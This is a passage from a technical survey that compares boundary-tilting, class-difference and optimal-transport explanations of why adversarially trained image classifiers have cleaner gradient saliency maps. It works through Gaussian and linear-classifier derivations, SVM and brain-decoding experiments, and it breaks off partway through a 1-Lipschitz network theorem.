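Suppose the second pixel in this example is zero in every image. The tilted classifier's output is then 0.6 times the first pixel, which has the same sign as the first pixel, so the two classifiers agree on every image that could occur. But the tilted classifier's boundary is 40% closer to the means, and its saliency map is brightest at the second pixel, which carries no information.

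If the second direction varies slightly, tilting the boundary along it changes a few classifications. Tanay and Griffin derive how many for data with a Gaussian distribution centered on the boundary. Let v₁ be the variance along the untilted weight vector and v₂ the variance along the direction of tilt. Tilting the weight vector from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ reclassifies a share

(1/π) [ arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) tan θ₁) ]

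of the points. The formula comes from stretching the flat direction until the cloud of points is round. In a round cloud, two lines through the center that meet at an angle θ have a share θ/π of the points between them. The stretching reduces the angle between the two boundaries, and with it the share of points that change sides.

In their example, the variance ratio is 10⁻⁶ and the tilt increases from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9 to 81 degrees. In the round cloud, these angles become 0.009 and 0.36 degrees, so only 0.2% of the points change class. If the direction of tilt is perpendicular to the difference between the means and the original boundary had no other deviation, the distance from each mean to the boundary falls by a factor of more than six. Larger tilts eventually reclassify many more points. By the same formula, a tilt to 99% of a right angle reclassifies about 2% of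 them, and a tilt to 99.9% reclassifies 18%.

The reverse argument matters more for saliency. Let σ be the standard deviation of one class along the weight vector. If the class has no strong outliers, a fair share of its points lie more than σ closer to the boundary than the class mean does. An accurate classifier must get some of those points right, so the mean must be more than σ from the boundary. If the boundary lies very close to the mean and the classifier is still accurate, σ must therefore be tiny, which means that the class hardly varies along the weight vector.

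Image data barely vary in many directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies in 216 of its 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. The other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. These tend to be directions of fine detail, because the power of natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency. A gradient composed mainly of them would look like static.

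### Three types of adversarial example

Some tilting is useful, since the nearest-centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by how far the boundary tilts away from that classifier's and whether the tilt improves accuracy. Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself, because the classes are not exact mirror images even though their means are. Type 1 affects classifiers that tilt no further than the most accurate linear classifier, where the tilt that causes the adversarial examples also lowers the error rate. Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further than that, although a less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate.

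The types should look different. On 3s and 7s, the nearest-centroid weights are the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and a person can recognize both digits in them. Type 1 deviations still follow features that help separate the classes, whereas type 2 deviations fit accidents of the training set and have what Tanay and Griffin call a "random noise aspect". They suspected that the adversarial examples of deep networks are type 2 and result from overfitting through some nonlinear equivalent of tilting.

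### What the support vector machines did

To produce type 2 examples, Tanay and Griffin modified the half-noise problem so that a classifier could overfit it, replacing 5% of the images in each class with pure noise but keeping the labels. No classifier can do better than chance on new noise images, so the lowest achievable error rate across all new images is 2.5%. A soft-margin SVM, which allows some training errors, misclassified 2.2% of the training images and stayed within 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid direction. A hard-margin SVM, which allows none, found an accidental direction that separated even the noise images, and its weight vector ended up 87 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and had no recognizable structure, much like those that fool deep networks.

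In an experiment on the MNIST 3s and 7s, the deviation angle rose steadily from 0.048 of a right angle to 0.92 as regularization weakened over seven levels, each ten times weaker than the one before. Test error was lowest at the middle level. It rose again at the three weakest levels, while training error approached zero.

The first column of figures in the table below comes from their experiments. The other two are new calculations that treat the weight vector as a saliency map and split it into parts parallel and perpendicular to the difference between the class means.

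| Classifier | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Cosine with the class-mean difference | Share of the map's squared length along that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, soft margin | 0.032 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Half-noise images, hard margin | 0.97 | 0.047 | 0.2% |
| MNIST, strongest regularization | 0.048 | 0.997 | 99.4% |
| MNIST, weakest regularization | 0.92 | 0.125 | 1.6% |

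Tanay and Griffin also sorted the directions perpendicular to the class-mean difference into 27 groups of decreasing variance, to see where the rest of each MNIST weight vector lay. At moderate levels of regularization, it lay mainly in high-variance groups. At the three weakest levels, it lay mainly in low-variance groups, and the weight vector began to look like noise. No weight vector had a component in the zero-variance groups, because a direction in which the data don't vary can't help fit the training set.

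A last experiment complicates the link with overfitting, because it shows that a boundary can be almost completely tilted without raising the test error. Before training, the experiment either rescaled each pixel to a common variance or whitened the images, which gives every principal component the same variance. With the best-performing regularization, test error fell slightly, to 1.2% and 1.5% respectively, but the deviation angles rose to 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. After whitening, a perturbation with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the class.

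### The smallest margin and the typical one

These results are compatible with the idea that larger margins go with better saliency maps, as long as we specify which margin is meant. They seem to contradict it because a hard-margin SVM maximizes the margin by design, yet its weights looked like noise.

In the SVM literature, "the margin" is the distance from the boundary to the closest training point, with misclassified points counted as negative. No linear classifier has a larger margin than the hard-margin SVM. On the corrupted half-noise images, though, the SVM increases this smallest margin by moving the boundary away from a handful of noise images and close to everything else. An uncorrupted image is about 35 from the nearest-centroid boundary, half the length of a vector with 5,000 entries of 1. Multiplying by the cosine in the table gives a distance of about 1.7 from the hard-margin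 boundary, assuming that it passes midway between the means, so the typical margin is about a twentieth of what the nearest-centroid boundary gives.

Ordinary training can have the same effect. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss ends up maximizing the smallest margin, according to earlier theory reviewed in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). The paper adds that deep networks have no such guarantee.

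Robustness tests instead measure how many correctly classified images have a margin larger than the attacker's budget. With a budget of 5, an attacker could flip practically every clean half-noise image under the hard-margin classifier and none under the nearest-centroid classifier. Adversarial training with that budget would have to leave many of the noise images vulnerable, and the clean ones would then pull the boundary upright. (The class-difference account addresses exactly which linear classifier robust training selects.) Larger margins can therefore help explain saliency maps only if "larger" means larger for most images.

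### From the tilt to the saliency map

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, applied the idea to saliency maps. They conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient of the loss is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so removing the tilt would make the gradient point along directions in which images vary. Changing an image along the gradient would then move it towards the other class instead of away from all images.

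In a two-class linear classifier, the loss gradient is exactly perpendicular to the decision boundary. In a two-class deep network, the gradient at an image is perpendicular to the surface of constant output through that image, but this surface need not be parallel to the boundary some distance away. With more than two classes, the gradient also combines contributions from several boundaries.

As a first check, they trained three small ReLU networks to separate two elongated clouds of points in the plane. The ordinary network's boundary tilted along the thin direction, and attacks on it moved points out of both clouds. Training against a small attack removed some of the tilt. Training against one twice as large removed more, and attacks on the resulting network moved points of one class towards the other. This shows that the mechanism can work, though only one direction was available for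 tilting.

To measure whether attacks on images stay near the data, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, a generative model that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it, on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The model should reconstruct an image less accurately if it is far from the training data, so they used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to measure how far the image is from the data. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks had smaller distances than those for ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks reduced the distances further.

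The way the attacks were run weakens this as evidence about gradients. They took 40 steps within a Euclidean budget of 12, at least three times the largest used in training, so each perturbation adds up gradients from many points, some far from the original image. A generative model may also reproduce smooth images better than speckled ones. If so, the test would detect smoothness whether or not the result resembled real data.

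Kim and colleagues then asked whether the cleaner gradients identify the pixels that matter. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 images with a constant, retrained a network on the altered images, and measured the loss of accuracy. A second test removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the map is good. The maps' scores generally rose with the strength of the attack used in training. In the second test, however, the plain gradients of networks trained against Euclidean attacks did not follow this pattern. Bhusal and colleagues later used a different removal test and found almost no change in the faithfulness of plain gradients, so the benefit appears to depend on how one measures it.

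Better scores came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, again with that one exception. Kim and colleagues present this as a practical trade-off. But if the tilt were entirely of type 2, removing it would not lower test accuracy and might even improve it. The steady loss suggests that robust training also removes type 1 deviations, which helped the classifier.

Kim and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and leave its theoretical justification to future work. They write that adversarial training confines the gradient to the "image manifold", which makes the idea sound like off-manifold robustness, the property on which the manifold accounts rest. But the tilting argument relies only on the class means and the variance in each direction. Since variance depends on how the data are distributed, this is still the least purely geometric of the geometric accounts.

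Removing the tilt can explain why the noise disappears, but not why a robust network's saliency map follows the outline of the particular dog in the photograph. The two-dimensional test can't reveal this limit. When a linear classifier has no tilt left, its gradient is the difference between the class means, which is the same for every image.

### Looking for the tilt in deep networks

A deep network has no single angle, but researchers can measure its margin in chosen directions. If the network is roughly affine around an image, the distance to the boundary within a subspace is the logit difference divided by the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace. A short distance means much of the gradient lies in that subspace.

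The boundary-tilting account predicts that distances to the boundary in low-variance directions should have little to do with accuracy, because tilting the boundary in those directions has almost no effect on accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) provides a good test, since it measures margins for collections of trained networks, first without restriction and then using only the three to eight directions in which the training data vary most. The restricted margins predicted accuracy much better. Averaged over eight tasks, the rank correlation between a network's mean margin and its test accuracy was 0.66 for restricted margins and 0.19 for ordinary ones.

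Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins at different spatial frequencies. After adversarial training, margins grew most at high frequencies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as they would if training removed a tilt towards fine detail. But in ordinary networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was already far away at high frequencies and closest at low ones, the opposite of what a tilt mainly towards fine detail should produce. The two findings may still be compatible, because each measurement covered only a small block of frequencies. A 224-by-224 image has 784 blocks of 8 by 8 frequencies, and most of them contain fine detail, so high frequencies could dominate the gradient as a whole even if each block contributed little.

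CIFAR-10 fits the tilting account better, although the tilt there is not overfitting. Ordinary networks trained on it had decision boundaries at similar distances from the images across the whole frequency spectrum. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, the new network became insensitive to them and lost only about 3% of its accuracy on the original test images. An ordinary network classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it relied on the high frequencies, even though a network trained without them was nearly as accurate.

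Melamed and colleagues found a different source for the noise. They consider a two-layer ReLU network whose training data lie entirely within a flat subspace of pixel space. Each first-layer weight vector changes during training only by multiples of the training images, so its component outside the subspace keeps its random starting value. If k of the m hidden units are active at an image, and ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace, then the part of the gradient outside the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

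√( kℓ / (2md) ).

With half the units active and half the dimensions outside, that is about 0.35, however long training lasts. It is random noise left over from initialization. Smaller initial weights shrink it, and so does a penalty on weight size, which makes the unused components decay at every step.

This differs from the SVM, whose weights never moved into directions without variance and whose noise enters because it helps to fit the training set. In the two-layer network, the noise is there from the start, and ordinary training doesn't remove it. Adversarial training could, since attacks have components outside the subspace and would provide a training signal for the weights in those directions. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers only ordinary training.

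The shape of a deep network's boundary is a further difficulty for the boundary-tilting account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly. A single tilted plane can't produce this pattern, because directions perpendicular to its weight vector never meet it. Nine planes, one for each rival class, can't either, because they could account for at most nine directions. The boundary must therefore bend around the image. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. The greater distance agrees with the account of Kim and his coauthors, which doesn't include the flattening. Paiton and colleagues leave the relation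 to Tanay and Griffin's overfitting hypothesis to future work.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes such a bent boundary. In this model, training first brings the boundary close to the whole surface that images lie on, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that each training image is on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary leads off the surface, so perturbations look like noise, as they do under tilting. But this boundary has no tilt for adversarial training to remove, and the training mainly deepens the dimples.

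### The dimension of a network's classes

The most recent test of this geometry measures how much of pixel space a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs it assigns to that class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this manifold by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence. They then estimated the manifold's dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions that hold most of the variance.

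The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have a lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust, and a manifold farther from random noise.

The tilting account would predict the growing distance but not the falling dimension. The inputs that a linear classifier assigns confidently to one class fill the space on one side of a plane. Tilting the plane changes which inputs those are, but they still extend in all 3,072 dimensions. An upright boundary even implies that the classifier ignores changes in low-variance directions, so it should accept inputs with any amount of fine noise. The most robust networks seem to limit how far each class extends in most directions, which rotating a plane cannot do.

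Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of these manifolds with the principal components of natural images. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly better than chance. This seems to be only indirect evidence against the idea that robust training turns a network towards the directions in which images vary. The network's output changes little along the directions in which a class extends furthest, whereas a saliency map shows the directions to which the output is sensitive, and for a linear classifier the two are perpendicular.

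The samples themselves offer more direct support. Samples from ordinary networks had the same flat frequency spectrum as the noise they started from, while those from robust networks had much more power at low frequencies, which made them closer to natural images though still short of them. Since the samples began as noise and the gradient steps caused most of the change, the gradients of robust networks must contain considerable coarse structure, as Kim and his coauthors' conjecture requires.

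## The class-difference account: what robust training does to a linear classifier

Boundary tilting identifies the directions that robust training should turn a classifier away from, but not the exact weights that result. For two classes with Gaussian distributions, a formula gives these weights. The most accurate linear classifier gives extra weight to features that vary little, even if they differ only slightly between the classes. As the attacker is allowed larger perturbations, the best classifier turns towards the line joining the class means, so its gradient looks more like the difference between the two average images.

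### The most accurate classifier

Suppose the two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common. Images of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each pixel varies within a class and how the pixels vary together. The origin is therefore halfway between the class means, μ and −μ.

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, so it is right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. This quantity is Gaussian with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and variance wᵀΣw, which makes the error rate

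Φ( −⟨w, μ⟩ / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The weights that minimize it are Σ⁻¹μ, a rule that statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. (They are also half the difference between the two classes' scores.)

If the pixels vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each pixel's mean by its variance. For two pixels with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01, the weights are (1, 10). The class means differ ten times as much at the first pixel, but the saliency map is ten times brighter at the second. The deviation angle between the weights and the class difference is 79 degrees.

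The second pixel's weight is justified by the information the pixel carries. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so its mean is one standard deviation from zero, as the first pixel's is. Either pixel alone would give an error rate of 15.9%, and together they give 7.9%. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, the second pixel was zero in every image and carried no information, but here it provides half of the evidence, even though its weight makes the map look wrong.

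### The best classifier under attack

A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can lower y⟨w, x⟩ by up to ε‖w‖. The error rate under attack is therefore Φ(−d), where

d = (⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw).

The best weights make d as large as possible. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change d, so the length of w is free. Setting the derivative of d to zero and choosing the most convenient length gives

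μ = Σw + (ε/‖w‖) w.

Solving for w gives

w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with c = ε/‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The robust classifier adds the same amount c to the variance in every direction before dividing by it. These are also the weights that would be most accurate, without any attack, if someone added independent random noise of variance c to every pixel.

Since c depends on the length of w, it remains to show that c grows with ε. The two equations give ε = c‖(Σ + cI)⁻¹μ‖. In a direction where the variance is v and the class mean has component m, the vector c(Σ + cI)⁻¹μ has component mc/(v + c). Its size grows from 0 to |m| as c increases, so ε and c rise together, and c tends to infinity as ε approaches ‖μ‖. When ε = ‖μ‖, the attacker can move both class means to the origin, and no classifier does better than chance.

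Adding c hardly matters in directions where the variance is much larger than c. Where the variance is much smaller, it removes most of the magnification. The result is a turn towards μ, and this holds for every μ. Let pᵢ be the share of μ's squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction of Σ, where the variance is vᵢ, and let aᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + c). The squared cosine between w and μ is

(Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ)² / Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ².

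Its derivative with respect to c has the same sign as (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ³)(Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ) − (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ²)², which is never negative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The angle therefore shrinks as the budget grows, unless μ lies entirely in directions of equal variance, in which case the angle is zero from the start.

For any distribution with these means and this covariance, Gaussian or not, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error under attack by 1/(1 + d²) when d is positive. The weights that maximize d also minimize this bound. The bound is loose, but it depends only on the positions of the class means and the variance in each direction.

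### The two-pixel example

The figures below are new calculations from these formulas. The weights are scaled so that the first is 1.

| Classifier | Weights | Angle to class difference | Distance from class mean to boundary | Error without attack | Error under attack at ε ≈ 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (1, 10) | 79° | 0.20 | 7.9% | 31% |
| Best at ε ≈ 0.13 (c = 0.1) | (1, 1) | 39° | 0.78 | 13.7% | 18.0% |
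| Best at ε ≈ 0.51 (c = 1) | (1, 0.2) | 5° | 1.000 | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| Nearest-centroid | (1, 0.1) | 0° | 1.005 | 15.6% | 18.9% |

A budget of 0.13 is enough to halve the angle and almost quadruple the distance to the boundary. Accuracy on clean images falls by 5.8 percentage points because the classifier relies less on an informative pixel.

The nearest-centroid classifier has the largest distance from class mean to boundary, but it isn't the most robust classifier in the table at ε ≈ 0.13. In this example, the best classifier converges to it only as ε approaches ‖μ‖ ≈ 1.005. Robust training thus turns the gradient towards the class difference but doesn't necessarily align them fully.

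If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, the class means are at most ‖μ‖ from it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves more generally that if the means of two classes are close together, every linear classifier with a low error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations.

### What is known about the optimum

The derivation above considers only linear classifiers. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two Gaussians with the same covariance, no curved boundary can do better than the best linear one. They pair up images from the two classes that an attacker could make indistinguishable. Any classifier must fail on at least one image of each pair, which gives a lower limit on the error of all classifiers, and in the Gaussian case a linear classifier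 reaches this limit.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates the result in a form that is easier to picture. The attacker shifts the two class means towards each other by a vector z, choosing the permitted shift that makes the classes hardest to tell apart. The best robust classifier is the one that would be most accurate on the shifted classes if there were no attack, and its weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z). For Euclidean attacks, z = cw, which gives the formula derived above. In the two-pixel example with ε ≈ 0.13, z is about (0.09, 0.09). The attack removes 9% of the class difference at the first pixel and 91% at the second, which is why the second pixel loses most of its weight.

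How far robust training turns the classifier depends on how the shape of the set of permitted perturbations compares with the shape of the data. Bhagoji and his coauthors point out that if the permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid with the same shape as Σ, the same classifier is optimal for every perturbation budget. The attacker can then make only small changes in directions where the data vary little, so those directions give it no special advantage, and robust training does not change the saliency map.

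Equal variance in all directions is a special case of this for Euclidean attacks. The most accurate classifier is then already the nearest-centroid one, and *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that with balanced classes it is also the most robust. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared adversarial training with using the sample class means when training data are limited. Under Euclidean attacks, the classifier built from the sample means was about as robust as the adversarially trained one, or more so.

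When one class is more common than the other, Dobriban and his coauthors find an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness, even with equal variances. This conflict needn't affect the saliency map. In the formula from *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021), the class proportions affect only the bias, which shifts the boundary without rotating it. So a loss of accuracy after robust training is not by itself evidence that the gradient has changed direction.

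The turn towards the class difference is also specific to Euclidean attacks. Suppose the variances are equal and the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. The best classifier's weights are then the entries of μ, each shrunk towards zero by ε, with entries smaller than ε set to zero. With μ = (1, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the weights go from (1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0), so robust training turns them about 6 degrees away from the class difference. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues study these attacks with balanced classes and pixels that vary independently. They show that the most accurate and the most robust classifiers are the same only when all the nonzero entries of μ have the same size and that size is at least ε. They consider this condition implausible in practice, but they also prove that the accuracy lost by choosing the most robust classifier is at most of order ε² for small ε.

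Regression gives a similar formula. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) derives the robust weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀, where θ₀ is the vector of true weights. Here λ corresponds to c, and Σθ₀, the covariance between the input and the quantity to be predicted, corresponds to μ. But λ stays at zero until the attack budget exceeds a threshold, whereas in classification any budget above zero changes the direction of the weights unless μ lies in directions of equal variance.

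These results describe the best possible classifier, which training may not find. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tests whether it does, using a simplified transformer that infers a linear classifier from labeled examples in its input. The data had ten active coordinates with different variances, so the most accurate direction differed from the most robust one. Adversarial training gave lower accuracy on clean data but much higher accuracy under attack, which kept approaching the theoretical optimum as the number of examples grew.

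### What Ilyas and colleagues prove

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) applied a model of this kind directly to saliency maps, but its theorems concern a different training problem from the one above. The learner estimates the mean and covariance of the two Gaussians by maximum likelihood, rather than minimizing classification errors, and then classifies with the estimated Σ⁻¹μ. The attacker perturbs each image to make it as unlikely as possible under the estimated distribution of its own class, which pushes the image away from its class mean but not specifically towards the other class.

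Their Theorem 2 states that robust learning still finds the true mean but overestimates the covariance. The robust estimate is

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the budget ε grows. The theorem covers only budgets below some positive threshold ε₀. It also relaxes the attacker's constraint: the attacker must apply one linear rule to all images, and the squared length of the perturbations has to equal ε² only on average. The paper argues that this version of the problem becomes identical to the original as the number of dimensions grows.

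The formula has almost the same effect as replacing Σ with Σ + cI. In a direction with variance v, the square root lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1/λ, so robust learning adds between 1/λ and 2/λ to every variance. In the two-pixel example with a budget of about 0.05, the formula gives an angle of 72 degrees between the weights and the class difference, compared with 73 degrees for the classifier with the lowest error under attack at that budget.

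Theorem 3 is about the gradient. For a given covariance, it considers all possible class means and finds the largest angle between the gradient and the class difference. It states that this worst-case angle is smaller for the robust classifier than for the ordinary one. The proof uses a known formula for the worst case,

cos(angle) = 2√κ / (1 + κ),

where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Robust learning adds to all variances, which brings κ closer to 1 and the cosine with it. If the variances are equal to begin with, both angles are zero and there is nothing to improve.

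The two-pixel example is a worst case. Its κ is 100, which gives a cosine of 20/101 and an angle of 79 degrees. With a budget of about 0.05, robust learning lowers κ to 45 and the worst-case angle to 73 degrees.

Theorem 3 compares two maxima, so it doesn't show whether the angle shrinks for a particular pair of classes. The formula in Theorem 2 implies that it does for every mean that doesn't already lie in directions of equal variance. This is because raising 1/λ increases small variances by a larger proportion than large ones, and the rest of the argument is like the one given above for c. The restrictions on the attacker and the budget still apply, and neither theorem covers deep networks or more than two classes.

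### Noise that carries information

The Gaussian model suggests that an ordinary classifier's noisy gradient can reflect real differences between the classes. Tanay and Griffin suspected that the noise came from overfitting instead, at least in deep networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn anything that generalizes from patterns people don't notice.

Ilyas et al. (2019) slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to that class. A fixed rule determined the new class from the original one. To a person, every image in the new training set appeared mislabeled. A network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. Since the visible content of the training images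 was consistently paired with the wrong labels, the network must have learned from the perturbations.

The result fits the account's claim that robust training discards useful evidence when it makes the saliency map cleaner. It doesn't show that this evidence lies in low-variance directions, as it does in the Gaussian model.

### Linear and nonlinear brain decoders

For images, it is hard to say what the correct map of a class difference would be. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied data for which they could estimate one. They used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project in which each person performed seven kinds of task, such as language, gambling and working memory. They trained classifiers on scans from 788 people to identify the task from a three-dimensional map of brain activation,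 and tested them on scans from another 95.

The comparison included a convolutional network and a linear version of it. The linear version had the same layers without the ReLUs, so it was equivalent to a single matrix of weights. Each network was trained with and without adversarial noise, which was limited to a Euclidean length of 95, or about a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel).

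They scored the saliency maps in two ways. For the first score, they subtracted a person's average activation map over all tasks from that person's map for one task, then correlated the result with the saliency map for the task. For the second, they took the difference between the person's activation maps for two tasks and compared it with the gradient that would change the prediction from one task to the other. Both scores therefore measure alignment with a class difference that is specific to each person.

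Adversarial noise improved the maps of both the linear and the nonlinear network. The nonlinear network with adversarial noise scored significantly higher than every other method on both measures. Its accuracy did not differ significantly with the noise (98.07%) and without it (98.39%). The linear network's accuracy rose significantly, from 95.66% to 99.19%.

This rise is the opposite of what the Gaussian formula predicts. If the ordinary linear network had been the most accurate linear classifier, robust training could only have lowered its accuracy. The ordinary network probably overfitted, since it was trained on about 5,500 maps of some 900,000 voxels each, and the adversarial noise probably acted as regularization.

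An experiment with artificial data supports this reading. McClure and his coauthors generated 32-by-32-pixel images in three classes, each with its own pattern of active squares, and added independent noise of the same variance to every pixel. Because the variances are equal, the most accurate linear classifier already has gradients along the class differences. Adversarial noise still improved the linear network's saliency maps, so it must have corrected errors caused by training on a finite sample. The study confirms that robust training can turn a linear classifier's gradient towards the class difference, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism in the Gaussian model, where the ordinary classifier has no finite-sample error to correct.

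### The same map for every input

Like boundary tilting, this account is limited because a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, whatever the values of μ, Σ and ε. For photographs of dogs and cats, robust training could at best produce a gradient that looks like a blurred difference between the average dog and the average cat, regardless of the breed or position of the dog in a given photograph.

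The Gaussian model can hide this problem because it places the origin midway between the classes. The average image of the first class is then μ, which is also the direction of the class difference, so a gradient that aligns with the class difference also aligns with the average image. Individual images still differ from μ because of variation within the class. Ordinary photographs aren't centered this way, since their pixel values are never negative.

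One method in the brain-imaging study compared each scan with the average scan for each task, much like a nearest-centroid classifier. On the artificial images, where the active squares were always in the same places, this method produced the best maps of each class's distinctive activity. Shifting the squares by up to one pixel from image to image made its maps worse than those of the adversarially trained networks. On the real scans, the location of activity varies between people, so the average difference between two tasks was a poor guide to the difference in one person's brain. There the method had the lowest accuracy, 91.33%, and its maps scored below those of every other method on the first measure.

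The linear maps in that study varied somewhat between people because the researchers plotted gradients of class probabilities instead of logits. The softmax mixes the weights of the seven classes in proportions that depend on the input. But every map is a combination of the same six differences between weight vectors, so it can't shift to match activity in a new location.

A ReLU network can have different saliency maps for different images, because it has different weights in each of its affine regions. Applying the class-difference account separately in every region would mean that robust training turns each set of weights towards some local difference between the classes. The formula doesn't give that local difference, because μ and Σ describe whole classes. To explain a map that follows the outline of one dog, we would need to replace the mean of the other class with something that depends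 on the photograph.

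## The transport account: gradients of 1-Lipschitz classifiers point to a counterpart in the other class

The class-difference account gives every image the same gradient because it compares whole classes. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, instead matches each image with a counterpart in the other class. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, proved that for one kind of network and one particular loss, the gradient at an image lies along the line between the image and its counterpart. Their theorem assumes a perfectly trained classifier with two classes, so its value as an explanation depends on how close real training comes to that ideal.

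### An output that guarantees a margin

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes faster than its input:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for all x and z.

Its gradient is therefore never longer than 1. Suppose a classifier predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative. At any point z on the decision boundary the output is zero, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. This holds for the nearest boundary point too, which means that

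ρ(x) ≥ |f(x)|.

If a 1-Lipschitz binary classifier outputs 3, no perturbation shorter than 3 can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that this guarantee takes only a single forward pass to compute. With more than two classes, if each logit is 1-Lipschitz, the guaranteed distance is half the difference between the two largest logits.

A network is 1-Lipschitz if all its layers are. Engineers can divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, or make it orthogonal so that it preserves lengths. Serrurier and his coauthors also replace ReLUs with a function that sorts values in pairs, because a ReLU that outputs zero blocks the gradient. For an ordinary network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so people use the product of the layers' constants instead, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic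 Segmentation* (2025) explains.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint alone does not change a gradient's direction. Dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz but leaves the decision boundary and the direction of every gradient unchanged. The robustness guarantee is then valid, but the radius it certifies may be a tiny fraction of the true margin. If 1-Lipschitz networks have better saliency maps, the training loss must be part of the reason.

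### Moving one class onto the other

We can think of the images of one class as piles of sand, and those of the other as holes with the same total volume. A transport plan lists how much sand to move from each pile to each hole. The optimal plan minimizes the average distance the sand moves.

Let μ be the distribution of the positive class, ν that of the negative class, and π a plan that matches images x from μ with images z from ν. For any 1-Lipschitz function f,

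E_μ[f(x)] − E_ν[f(z)] = E_π[f(x) − f(z)] ≤ E_π[‖x − z‖].

The left side doesn't depend on the plan, and the right side doesn't depend on f. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, states that the best f and the best plan make the two sides equal. This can only happen if f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖ for practically every matched pair. The output must then fall at the maximum rate, one unit per unit of distance, all the way along the straight path from x to z. Since the gradient can't be longer than 1, only one gradient achieves that:

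∇f(x) = (x − z) / ‖x − z‖.

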